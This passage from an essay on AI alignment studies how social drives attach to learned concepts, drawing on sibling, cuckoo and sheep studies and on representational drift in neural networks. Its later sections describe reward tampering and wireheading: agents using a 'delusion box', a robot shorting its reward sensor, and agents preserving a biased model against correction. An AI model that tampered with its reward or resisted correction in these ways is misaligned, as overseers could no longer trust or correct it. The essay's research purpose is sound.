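The research involved more than 600 people. For altruism, 154 students reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney, which gave 287 pairs. In the 185 pairs without the maternal cue, altruism rose with the number of years the siblings had lived together between birth and 18 (a correlation of 0.41). In the 102 pairs with the cue, altruism was high and the years made almost no difference. Without the cue, it took about 14 to 18 years of living together to produce the same level of feeling.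 Disgust at the idea of sex with the sibling followed a similar pattern.

The most direct test used older step-siblings and adoptive siblings, whom the students knew were unrelated to them. Altruism still increased with years of shared residence (correlation 0.38), but there were only 22 pairs, and the result was barely significant on a one-tailed test.

Lieberman and colleagues conclude that cues override beliefs when the two conflict, but their supplementary results are less clear about altruism. Among students with older siblings, beliefs about the relationship predicted altruism even after allowing for shared residence (a partial correlation of 0.29). The partial correlation for shared residence, after allowing for belief, was only 0.12. For sexual aversion, only shared residence mattered. Helping a sibling therefore seems to depend partly on a learned concept, "he is my brother", while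 sexual aversion depends more on the cue of shared residence.

Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, repeated the analysis in six samples from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. Without the maternal cue, altruism rose with shared residence in all six samples, significantly in five, but with the cue it didn't rise significantly in any. One of the Californian samples has the same age range, mean age and standard deviation as the 2007 student sample, so it probably isn't a new test. Beliefs about relatedness again had a separate effect.

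Their figures for different kinds of younger sibling show how far feelings can depart from relatedness. Altruism is on a scale where 0 is roughly the average for the sample:

| Younger sibling | Relatedness | Pairs with the maternal cue | Altruism, California and Belgium | Altruism, California and Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | 96–99% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Half, same mother | 0.25 | 94–100% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
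| Half, same father | 0.25 | 0% | −0.35 | −0.49 |
| Step | 0 | 0% | −0.56 | −0.67 |

Half-siblings with the same mother did not differ significantly from full siblings, although they are only half as closely related. Half-siblings with the same father did not differ significantly from step-siblings, who aren't related. Seeing one's father with the newborn made no detectable difference. Some of these comparisons involved few people.

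This evidence has the same weakness as the toddler's. The researchers recorded the maternal cue as present only if the participant had lived with the baby from birth and had the same biological mother. The drive could therefore have attached to the sight of one's mother with a baby or to the knowledge that the baby is hers. Lieberman and colleagues found that the combined measure predicted altruism better than either of its parts, which favours their theory but doesn't show what the older child's brain responded to.

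Later results are mixed. Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues (2020), in *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, surveyed 196 people about their childhood relationships with siblings. Closer relatedness went with better relationships only among siblings who had not lived together. This agrees with the idea that shared residence stands in for relatedness, but only two of the siblings listed as having lived together were step-siblings. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* did not find the expected effect of living with a sibling of the other sex, but its authors call the sample too small for further analysis.

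The cues can also produce false positives on a large scale. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in communal groups and seldom married each other. In Taiwan, some families adopted an infant girl as a future wife for their son, and these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than others. Sznycer and colleagues take both as evidence that the children's brains had classed their companions as siblings, though they acknowledge that Leavitt, and later Shor and Simchai, have challenged this research.

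Belding's ground squirrels show how a second kind of cue can help. Squirrels that grow up together are equally peaceful towards each other as adults whether or not they are related. But sisters that grow up apart are less aggressive to each other than unrelated females, apparently because they recognise a similar scent. The scent lets squirrels recognise relatives they have never lived with, although it doesn't stop them from accepting an unrelated nestmate.

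### Cuckoo hosts

When a drive attaches to a target early in life, a single bad example can do lasting harm. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of small birds such as reed warblers. The hosts often recognise and reject a foreign egg, but they go on feeding a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own young. Grim, Kleven and Mikulica (2003), in *Nestling discrimination without recognition*, describe a theoretical model that explains why it would usually be a mistake for hosts to learn what their chicks look like from their first brood.

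A young cuckoo pushes the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest, so a bird whose first brood contains a cuckoo sees only the cuckoo. If the bird learned from that brood, it would take cuckoos for its own young and reject its real chicks for the rest of its life. Learning to recognise eggs is much safer because the host's own eggs are usually there beside the cuckoo's, so the worst likely outcome is that the bird accepts both kinds.

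A simplified calculation shows how strong this argument is. Let $q$ be the chance that a cuckoo takes over any given brood. Count a successful brood as 1, and let $b$ be what the parents gain by abandoning a cuckoo chick, for example because they have time to nest again. A bird that accepts every chick gets $1-q$ from each later brood on average. A bird that learns from its first brood gets nothing later if that brood was a cuckoo's, so its average is

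$$(1-q)\big[(1-q)+qb\big]$$

The learning bird's payoff minus that of the bird that accepts everything is $q(1-q)(b-1)$. This is positive only if $b$ is greater than 1, meaning that getting rid of a cuckoo is worth more than raising a whole brood. By then the cuckoo has already destroyed the brood, so $b$ will normally be well below 1. With $q = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, the bird that accepts everything gets 0.90 per brood and the one that learns gets 0.855. Making cuckoos rarer doesn't change which bird does better, because it reduces the benefit of learning along with the risk.

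The model also predicts that hosts will recognise parasite chicks more often when the chicks grow up alongside the hosts' own young, and most known cases are of this kind. One exception is the reed warbler, which deserts about 15 per cent of cuckoo chicks, but Grim and colleagues suggest that hosts could do this without recognising the chick, for instance by giving up on one that demands too much food. Some biologists prefer the simpler explanation that hosts seldom reject chicks because parasites are too rare for a defence to evolve.

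American coots sometimes lay eggs in each other's nests, and parents learn from the first chick to hatch and judge the others against it. When researchers arranged for the first chick to be a stranger's, the parents rejected their own young. This rarely happens in nature because coots seldom add an egg to another nest until some of the owner's eggs are already there, so the owner's chicks usually hatch first and the rule works.

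### Where the cues are good enough

One could argue that these cases are unusual and may not matter much to a theory of social drives. Most people love their actual siblings, most birds feed their own chicks, and most children who hear crying grow up to care about more than the sound. Evolution had a very long time to find cues that lead to a suitable target.

The reply is reasonable for the environments in which those cues evolved. A cue's reliability depends on what else in the environment can produce it. Suppose a cry detector can't tell a recording from a real child. If one cry in a thousand is a recording, the detector is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If half of the cries are recordings, the same detector is right half of the time. Living together was a good sign of kinship where mothers kept their children with them, but a poor one on a kibbutz. Similarly, feeding whatever is in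 the nest works well for birds where there are no cuckoos.

"Good enough" also means good enough for reproduction. A host that accepts every chick reproduces more successfully on average than one that learns to recognize its own, even though it may spend weeks feeding a cuckoo. Selection tolerates an error if avoiding it would reduce reproduction more than the error does, regardless of how the error affects the individual that the drive overlooks.

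An artificial learner would develop in an environment its designers had chosen, with cues that evolution has not tested. Byrnes (2026) warns that human social instincts have always worked together with a human body, culture and pace of life, so the same drives may not lead to the same behaviour in an AI. The same caution applies to a simulated child with a realistic cry detector. Whether its drive attaches to distress or to noise will depend on how often the programmer lets one occur without the other, and on whether another cue is present when that happens.

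## When the concept changes after the drive has attached to it

A toddler with lucky early experiences may end up with a drive attached to the right concept, so that she feels bad whenever she thinks another child is in pain. But her concept of pain keeps changing as she learns. By the time she is thirty, it covers migraine, grief and people who joke about their chemotherapy, and different neurons may represent it. Her brain fitted the link between concept and drive to the old pattern of neural activity, so the link may no longer work.

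### A fixed link to two features

In a simple example, a world model has only two features, and a partner is either in pain, playing roughly or resting. At first, feature 1 is active when the partner is in pain and feature 2 is active when the partner is playing. The predictor is a fixed weighted sum, $g = v_1z_1 + v_2z_2$, with weights (1, 0), so it outputs 1 when the partner is in pain and 0 otherwise.

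The world model then picks up that pain and rough play have a lot in common, such as noise and fast movement, and it reorganizes. Feature 1 now stands for how agitated the partner is, and feature 2 for whether the agitation is unpleasant (+1) or pleasant (−1). The new features are the sum and the difference of the old ones:

$$z_1' = z_1 + z_2, \qquad z_2' = z_1 - z_2$$

| Partner | Old features | Reading | New features | Reading with the old weights | Reading with weights (0.5, 0.5) |
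|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In pain | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Playing roughly | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Resting | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The world model has lost no information, and new weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would restore the original readings exactly. With the old weights, the agent gets the full penalty when its partner is happily wrestling, and training will teach it to break up the game. The world model's own training doesn't discourage such a change, because the model learns by predicting observations and both codes support the same predictions. Changes that leave the weighted sum the same are harmless, and with thousands of features instead of two, a lot of change could be of that kind.

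A concept can also split. For example, an older child learns to tell real injuries from pretended ones. If her world model keeps the old pattern for pretence and builds a new one for real injury, the drive stays attached to the pattern for pretence, and the new pattern starts with no connection to the drive. Or the old pattern may disappear because it no longer helps with prediction.

If innate cues keep training the predictor, they can correct the wrestling mistake quickly. With the learning rate of 0.2 used earlier, each bout of play in which no distress detector fires multiplies the false reading by 0.6. After five bouts it falls to 0.08, while the reading for pain is still 1. But if the partner doesn't play for a year after the change, the predictor makes no errors to learn from, and the false reading is still there when the next game starts.

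### Drift in networks and brains

The nearest engineered equivalent of a short-term predictor is a probe, a small predictor that AI researchers often train to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that when the network continued training, the probes' accuracy fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps.

The information was still in the network. Dingeto compared the network's activity on the same inputs before and after the extra training, and fitted an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant shift) between the two without using labels. The map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance, so the encoding had also stretched or skewed. According to Dingeto, Duan (2026) reports the same drift and the same fix in models with 2 billion and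 7 billion parameters.

In another of Dingeto's experiments, the network did lose information. Training pushed its activity towards a second network's reconstruction of it, and even newly trained probes then did worse at reading the relevant facts. The network still predicted text as well as before, so a learner can apparently lose a concept that a drive depends on without becoming less competent in general.

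Some probes stay accurate for much longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to forecast whether a language model would succeed at a task, and scored the forecasts on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One kind of probe, trained at step 200,000, still scored about 0.75 on the finished model, while another kind fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Some of these probes may have stayed accurate because success at a task is a broad property that probably depends a good deal on how hard the question is. It isn't clear whether "my partner is in pain" would behave more like task success or more like the specific facts that Dingeto's probes read.

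In animals, the neurons that respond to a familiar thing change over time, even when the thing and the animal's behaviour towards it don't. Neuroscientists call this representational drift and have reported it in the primary olfactory cortex, which processes smells. The neurons that respond to an imprinted chick's training object also change during the first day. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an AI model trained on program code, where behaviour settles but the neurons underlying it keep changing. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slower drift in the underlying representation.

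Because neurons change, linking a social drive to a fixed set of them is a risky design. But behaviour stays stable despite this drift, so brains cope somehow, either because whatever reads the neurons keeps adjusting or because most of the drift is in harmless directions. Drift alone therefore doesn't show that an innate drive ever loses its target.

### Whether the link should keep learning

Continued training is an imperfect remedy because the labels have faults of their own. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes a dilemma for a system that trains an AI's gut reactions by labeling things as good or bad, or honest or dishonest. If the training never stops, the AI will sooner or later reach situations, perhaps because of a new technology, in which the labels no longer match what its designers intended, and its reactions will follow the labels. If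 the training stops, the AI keeps learning about the world, and its existing reactions gradually stop meaning what they used to.

The toddler's cry detector misses the 40 per cent of pain cases that are silent. If her two features respond to silent and noisy pain in the same way, her reading for all pain will stay around 0.6 with continued training. If she later develops a third feature that separates the two, the predictor can fit the detector perfectly, and her reading for silent pain will fall to 0. A richer world model therefore makes this side of the dilemma worse, because it lets the predictor copy the detector's errors more exactly.

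Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* had described the same trade-off in 2025 as a question of how closely an agent's desires should fit its reward. In his account, a brain-like AI has one algorithm that learns facts and another that learns desires. Being told that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only what you know, while finding a new activity pleasant gives you a new desire. A designer could pause or limit the second algorithm, but the AI needs the first to be useful.

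If an agent's desires fit the reward too closely, the agent exploits the reward's flaws. If they fit too loosely, they depend on what the agent happened to learn first, which Byrnes considers a minor problem, and on concepts that keep changing, which he considers a major one. He compares a motivation built on a concept such as "human flourishing" to a building on shifting sand. People find this instability hard to notice in themselves because they consult all of their moral feelings when they ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. An AI that had the concept without the feelings could not do this. Byrnes expects it to make blatant mistakes, though he admits he has no crisp argument for this.

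Stopping early works in ordinary machine learning when the true pattern is simpler than the noise, because the learner picks it up first. Byrnes doubts that the desires we want are the simpler ones. If he is right, stopping the learning of desires early would preserve the wrong desire.

He thought more highly of selective pauses, like the one in his theory of human sympathy, where the predictor for other people doesn't learn in their absence. As an example, he imagines an all-powerful being that offers to get his spouse a small bubble tea in exchange for destroying a planet of happy aliens, far beyond the reach of any signal. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know. In 2025 he partly attributed this refusal to the pause. In 2026 he decided he had linked pauses too strongly to kindness in general. He now says that a pause by itself produces things like phobias, and that the kindness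 comes from a reward that responds to the right thing, here the belief that the aliens are happy.

A selective pause also doesn't stop the drift. It keeps you from learning that a friend doesn't count just because she is absent, but your world model keeps changing while she is away, and nothing adjusts the link to match until somebody triggers the detectors again.

Links can also get stuck without a designed pause. Byrnes discusses what the writer Scott Alexander calls a "trapped prior". If the thought of spiders causes alarm, the brain has no independent signal that the alarm was unnecessary, and thousands of harmless spiders may fail to change the reaction. The same problem could arise if a confident predictor were allowed to supply its own labels so that it could follow a concept as it drifts. In the two-feature example, such a predictor would output 1 for rough play and use that 1 as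 the label, so there would be no error to correct it.

A reader of the 2025 post objected that an AI could handle an unfamiliar case as people do, by thinking about it for longer and consulting its moral intuitions, wherever it got them. The reader thought that language models already do this to some extent, and that a lot of human morality comes from culture and reasoning rather than instinct. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century had the utilitarian's equal concern for everyone, yet some people now feel it viscerally. If that is right, a change in concepts sometimes extends a drive to more people instead of breaking it. Byrnes had answered part of the objection in a footnote, pointing out that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A language model's sensible answers about odd futures are therefore weak evidence about cases that are really new.

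Byrnes says he spent a long time rejecting one plan because of the first half of the dilemma and the next because of the second. He now thinks both halves are a fact of life that people would face even if nobody could build such an AI. If he has to choose, he tentatively prefers to keep updating, partly because people already live like this, and partly because an AI that cares about its values can use foresight to protect them, as Byrnes does when he avoids cigarettes so that he won't start wanting them. He would also set the AI to work on what to do about advanced AI before the world fills up with new technology. This would postpone some of the situations where the labels fail, but he concedes that it wouldn't postpone all of them, since hard thinking about philosophy can upset a person's concepts without any new technology.

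The appeal to human life is weaker than it looks, because on Byrnes's theory people update their social reactions only in certain circumstances. That makes them an example of a mixture, not of continuous updating. Byrnes also points out that foresight would let an AI with bad desires avoid the experiences that might correct them.

### Carrying a goal into a new world model

In an older approach, the agent translates its goal instead of retraining it. An ontology is the set of things that a world model represents as existing. If an agent replaces its ontology, its goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines an agent whose task is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and which understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms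 are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

His proposal is to build a map $F$ from each state in the new model to a set of probabilities over states in the old one. If $U_0$ is the original goal, the value of a new state $s$ is the average

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s_0} F(s_0 \mid s)\,U_0(s_0)$$

To find $F$, he adds a second map $B$ in the other direction and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. If you translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, you should get what the new model predicts. The two models should also expect the same observations. The program therefore looks for the maps that minimize

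$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, B\,T_0^x F\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0F\big)$$

plus the same terms with the models exchanged. Here $T^x$ contains the chances of moving from one state to another after action $x$, $A$ contains the chances of each observation, the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends with the old ends and split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old inner cells (0.503 and 0.496). The translated goal gave the new right end a value of 1 and every other cell a value of 0, as most people would expect.

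The right end is an easy goal because the agent can see when it has reached it. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give a value of 1 to the new second cell and 0.503 to the middle one. The agent's senses can't tell the inner cells apart, so the translation can use only their positions, and it gives some value to the wrong cell. The concept "in pain" is more like an inner cell than an end, because the agent's senses don't clearly show when it applies.

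De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and becomes unworkable when there are too many. He also considers defining the goal on the agent's observations, which would avoid the crisis because the senses stay the same when the model changes. The innate-cue reward can't drift for the same reason. De Blanc finds observation-based goals unsatisfactory because the signal is only a stand-in for the changes in the world that the agent's builders care about.

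Both his translation and Dingeto's map need the old model and the new one side by side. A brain overwrites the old model as it learns, so an innate circuit has nothing to compare with the new one. An engineer can save a copy. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a model to invent useful problems in mathematics and programming, and bases the reward on a probe that reads a frozen copy of the original model. The reward for a given problem therefore stays the same as the model in training changes. A social drive built like this would keep its target, but it would be limited to the copy's understanding of people. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found that a stable reader doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the long run.

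Dingeto's preferred solution was to train simple readers together with the network, so that their errors also shape the network and keep the chosen content readable. This made the network only very slightly worse at predicting text. However, the method requires correct answers throughout training, and an animal gets only those its innate cues supply.

People seem to keep their sympathies through most changes of belief. In a 2012 essay that Byrnes quotes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Wei Dai suggests that this is because everyday thinking divides the world into oneself, other people and matter, and most new beliefs leave that division alone. Even losing faith in God only removes one item from this picture. Physics has no basic category of persons and no quantity for their pain, but people who learn physics keep the old picture for daily use and use the equations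 where they help. Dai doubts that this would still work in a future of copied or merged minds, where it may be unclear how many people there are. On this view, human drives have survived so far partly because hardly anybody has revised the concept of a person that they depend on.

### Lambs raised by goats

The best animal evidence on how long a learned social target lasts comes from farm animals. In *Mothers determine sexual preferences* (1998), Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues gave newborn lambs to goat mothers and newborn kids to sheep. There were 21 lambs and 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* (1998). Kendrick reports in a 2002 lecture, *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?*, that the fostered animals always had contact with adults and young of their own species. Some grew up with a sibling of their own species and others with one of the foster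 species, and normally raised animals lived in the same mixed flocks for comparison.

As adults, the fostered males almost always chose to socialize and mate with their foster mother's species, although they would mate with their own if they had no other choice. Fostered females chose each species about equally often. The animals showed the same preferences when choosing between photographs of faces. Having a sibling of their own species made no difference. Normally raised animals chose their own species. Fostered young also played and groomed more like the foster species, but their calls, climbing and browsing stayed typical of their own.

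The researchers then kept the animals with only their own species and tested them again every year. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that the males' preferences had hardly changed after three years. Within one to two years, the females would mate only with their own species. They kept some social interest in females of the other species, so the 1998 paper was a little too strong in calling the maternal influence on females "totally reversible".

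An earlier experiment found much more flexibility in males. In *Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats*, Price and Tomlinson (1979) took male lambs and kids from their mothers before they had suckled, and raised them on bottled milk in 15 lamb-kid pairs behind solid walls. At about eight months, the lambs from these pairs spent as much time near a herd of goats as goats did, and the kids behaved like sheep. After five weeks in one mixed group and then 34 to 90 days with only their own species, they no longer differed from animals raised in same-species pairs.

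The evidence is weaker for the lambs than for the kids. The test herd of goats was livelier than the sheep, and in the second round four of the nine comparison sheep also spent most of their time beside the goats. A lamb that still liked goats would therefore not have stood out. Price and Tomlinson measured the company their animals kept rather than their mating, and raised them without mothers. Kendrick and his colleagues think the bond with the mother makes the effect last, and the two experiments are consistent with that.

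In terms of Byrnes's dilemma, the females look like learners that keep updating and the males like learners that have stopped. The males' link kept working for three years, which counts against the idea that a fixed link soon becomes meaningless. But a sheep's face is easy to recognize, and a ram has little reason to revise its concept of one. Nobody recorded whether the neurons involved had changed, so the link may have been fixed, or it may have kept adjusting in a way that preserved the preference. The males also show a drawback of stopping, since years among their own kind did not correct a target that was a mistake in evolutionary terms.

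### Why a simulator variable cannot drift

A reward based on the simulator's true state is computed the same way however much training changes the agent's network. The agent's policy and value function depend on features that change, but further training on that reward can correct them. A drive that reads a learned concept in a fixed way has no comparable signal to correct it.

Replacing the true state with a learned reading would bring back part of the problem, even in a very simple world. Dingeto's probes failed because the network had changed its internal encoding, which could happen even to a network learning only about apples. The other part of the problem, where the learner revises what it thinks exists, requires a world with something left to discover. Cleanup and Harvest contain a few kinds of object, which stay the same throughout training. No player pretends or has a hidden sorrow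 that an agent could learn to recognize with experience. Simulated partners come with their pain labeled, which Wei Dai observed is not true of real people. The label covers every way in which these partners can suffer, so the agent will never discover that its idea of suffering was too narrow.

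## When the learner can change what its drive perceives

Even if a drive has attached to the right concept and the concept never changes, the drive's reading still depends on where the learner looks, what it pays attention to and what it believes, all of which it partly controls. If the thought of a friend in pain is unpleasant, anything that ends the thought brings relief, even if the friend is still in pain. Muffling a crying partner is a crude way to get this relief, and an agent with a world model has subtler ways.

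### Four ways to lower the reading

| What the agent does | Example | Effect on an innate cue | Effect on a learned reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the outward signs | Makes the partner stop crying | Lowers it | Lowers it, unless the agent keeps the injury in mind |
| Avoids the sight | Leaves the room | Lowers it | Lowers it as the partner slips from mind |
| Directs attention elsewhere | Stays, but thinks about dinner | Little, if the detector works without attention | Lowers it |
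| Comes to believe that the partner doesn't suffer or doesn't count | Decides that the partner is pretending | None | Lowers it, even face to face |

Helping has a disadvantage against all of these, because the helper usually has to look. Suppose a friend has a cut that will hurt for ten minutes unless somebody dresses it, which takes four minutes and adds an effort penalty of 0.5. The drive's penalty is 0.9 a minute while the agent attends to the friend, 0.1 while its mind is elsewhere, and 0 once the cut is dressed. The total penalty for helping is then 4 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 4.1. The total for noticing the cut for one minute and thinking about something else for the other nine is only 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8. With a true-state reward that subtracts 1 for each minute of pain, the total penalty would be 4.5 for helping and 10 for ignoring the friend.

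An agent can learn to ignore the friend without planning to. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before an improvement in reward, so if a child happens to glance out of the window and feels better, she becomes more likely to glance away next time. She can learn to leave the room or silence the cry in the same way. She can also learn to think about something else, if reward can train the choice of what to think about. Byrnes thinks it can, and in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* he describes control of attention and of movement as loopholes through which desires can influence beliefs.

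Deliberate self-deception takes foresight, but ordinary reinforcement can produce the same belief in small steps. The thought "she's probably exaggerating" brings a little immediate relief, so it occurs more easily the next time. A false belief makes bad predictions, which should lead the world model to correct it. But the model can learn only from evidence that reaches it, and an agent that has learned to look away gets less of that evidence. The agent needs foresight mainly for steps whose benefit it has never experienced, such as asking a hospital not to phone with bad news.

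### Agents that control their own inputs

In the classic theoretical treatment, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave the agent as much foresight as possible. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and its surroundings, which the agent could program to replace any observation with another. They asked which of four idealized agents, none of which a real computer could run, would use the box.

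An agent that maximizes reward would use it, because the reward arrives as part of the observation and the box can set it permanently to the maximum of 1. Let $P$ be the agent's confidence that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using the box in a world that has one. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

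$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average reward of 0.6, this happens by the time the agent is 71 per cent sure that the box exists. With an average of 0.9, the agent may need to be 91 per cent sure, because an agent that is already doing well has more to lose if it is wrong about the box.

An agent whose goal is defined on its observations, such as seeing its friend smile, would use the box to show itself the smile. An agent whose goal is to predict its observations would use the box to make them repetitive and so easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box, because observations it had programmed would teach it nothing about the world outside. Ring and Orseau point out that the reward maximizer can fake its reward and still receive accurate information about everything else, whereas the goal seeker and the predictor have to give up accurate observations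 of the world.

A drive that reads the learner's own world model is an intermediate case. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* observes that an agent has less reason to corrupt its observations if it also needs them to choose its actions. If the reward has a separate input, the agent can corrupt that input without impairing its choice of actions. The agent would therefore have more reason to wear earplugs that block only crying than a blindfold, which would also make it hard to find the door.

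Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied whether an agent could discover that its reward signal was wrong. They write the observed reward in state $s$ as

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

where $\dot R$ is the true reward and $C_s$ is whatever the state does to the signal. One of their examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The robot can't tell from its rewards alone whether the shower really is that good.

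In their first theorem, they prove that without some assumption about the possible errors, no agent can do much better than any other in the worst case. The proof pairs every world with its opposite. If quiet partners are content in one world and the reading is correct, then in the other they are in despair and the reading is exactly backwards. Both worlds produce the same readings whatever the agent does, so the agent can't learn from experience which one it is in, and any policy that does well in one does badly in the other.

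Assuming that few states are corrupt isn't enough to fix this. Everitt and colleagues showed that even in a set of easy worlds where at most two states give false rewards, an agent can settle permanently in one of the worst states. With 100 states of uncertain reliability, it can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 at every step. This happens even to an agent that treats its reward only as evidence about the true reward and has no incentive to exploit errors.

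The agent learns how good a state is only by being in it, so when a state seems better than it is, the agent gets no evidence to the contrary. Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent learn about a state from elsewhere, for instance through stories or a supervisor's evaluation. If at most $q$ vantage points are misleading, a majority vote among reports from more than $2q$ of them gives the state's true value. A man who finds it peaceful to sit beside his crying sister with headphones on could learn from neighbours how she really was, and three sources would be enough if at most one were unreliable.

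This works when the error depends on where the learner is. Everitt and colleagues say that other kinds of error, such as a supervisor's poor judgment, probably need a different analysis. A biased belief stays with the learner everywhere, so if the man has decided that his sister exaggerates, he may discount what all three neighbours tell him.

### Judging plans by present values

Most people would refuse a pill that made them believe their sick child was well. Bill Hibbard, who has proposed building AI with the same sort of motivation, gives another example in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He cares about the well-being of his dogs, which he judges from his mental model of them and not directly from what he sees, so he wants to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are. He can still watch films, because they change only his model of a make-believe world.

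The general idea is to evaluate a plan with the model and values that the agent has now:

$$V(\text{plan}) = \sum_s P_{\text{now}}(s \mid \text{plan})\,U_{\text{now}}(s)$$

$P_{\text{now}}$ is the current model's forecast of the future state of the world, and $U_{\text{now}}$ is how much the agent currently values each outcome. Suppose the agent's partner is in severe pain, with a distress of 1, and the pill would lower the agent's reading of that distress to 0.05. An agent that forecasts its own future reward scores the pill −0.05 and swallows it. An agent that uses the formula forecasts that its partner will still be in pain, scores the pill −1, and looks for a doctor.

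*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) agrees that an agent whose goal depends only on the inner state of its world model has no incentive to delude itself directly. But it adds that an agent that is still learning what to value can do so indirectly, by shifting the evidence towards goals that are easier to satisfy. A person could do something similar by seeking out people who say that all beggars are frauds.

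The formula also protects only against plans. Reinforcement still acts on whatever the agent does, so someone who would refuse the pill can drift into the habit of not visiting a sick friend. Each missed visit brings some relief, and the person never considers a plan to stop caring.

A biased model is harder to deal with, because the formula relies on the model. Suppose helping costs 0.2 and would relieve distress of 1 if the partner is really in pain. An agent that thinks this is 90 per cent likely expects a net gain of 0.7 from helping. If earlier relief has taught it that the partner usually pretends, and it now puts the chance at 10 per cent, it expects to lose 0.1 and doesn't help. At this point it is acting sensibly on a false belief, not trying to deceive itself. Hibbard acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that his approach needs an accurate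 model, and adds that an inaccurate one also causes simpler disasters, as when a person mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself.

The remedy can even keep the agent from correcting its bias. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that wants its future self to pursue its present goals may have a reason to preserve its present model, because a different model could change what the reward responds to. If the present model is wrong about who suffers, the agent may resist the experiences that would correct it. A second design, in which the agent plans as if its model will never change, removes the reason to interfere with the model but gives the agent no reason to improve it.

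### Why people look away, and why they sometimes don't

Byrnes applies this reasoning to people in *Social drives 1*. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, which motivates people to help but also to stop their sympathy from responding. The easiest way is to look away and think about something else, but Byrnes believes that people also talk themselves into the other mistakes that shrink a moral circle, such as seeing the sufferer as an enemy. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says that people constantly make such choices without noticing, largely based on which option feels better.

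He finds it puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend, and he suggests several reasons why people do. They enjoy imagining themselves as someone others would admire for their compassion. Anxiety pulls their attention back to what they would rather ignore. Love may help, as may a general drive to think about other people and spend time with them.

The example of the cut shows how strong these forces have to be. Suppose that in each of the nine minutes after the agent looks away, its attention has a chance $p$ of returning to the friend for the whole minute. The average penalty for ignoring the friend is then $1.8 + 7.2p$, which exceeds the 4.1 penalty for helping once $p$ is above about 0.32. Without these returns of attention, imagined approval would have to be worth more than 2.3 to make helping the better option. A person who worries may therefore be more likely to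 help than a calm person with equally strong sympathy.

The best-known experiments on this choice are in *Empathy Is Hard Work* (Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, 2019). In the basic version, participants chose 40 times between two decks of cards, each of which led to a photograph of a child refugee. One deck came with an instruction to share the child's feelings and write a sentence about them, and the other with an instruction to stay detached and describe the child's age and gender. Participants were therefore choosing what to attend to, not whether to look. Nobody asked them to donate or help.

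Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, participants chose empathy 36 per cent of the time on average, and they chose it less often as the task went on. Later studies varied the faces and the participants' confidence:

| Comparison | How often participants chose empathy |
|---|---|
| Cameron and colleagues, angry or sad faces (three studies) | 41%, 35%, 37% |
| Cameron and colleagues, happy faces (same three studies) | 34%, 34%, 38% |
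| Cameron and colleagues, told they were average at empathy and excellent at describing (two studies) | 22%, 33% |
| Cameron and colleagues, told the reverse (same two studies) | 48%, 51% |
| Moche and colleagues, single person | 34% |
| Moche and colleagues, group of people | 53% |

These results support Byrnes's account less than they seem to. If people avoided empathy to escape secondhand distress, they should have avoided happy faces less, but they didn't. Participants rated empathy as harder work than describing, and they stopped avoiding it when told they were good at it. Cameron and colleagues conclude that people were mainly saving effort. Byrnes himself notes that, in theory, sympathy should make people go out of their way to share in others' joy, and that he struggles to think of examples.

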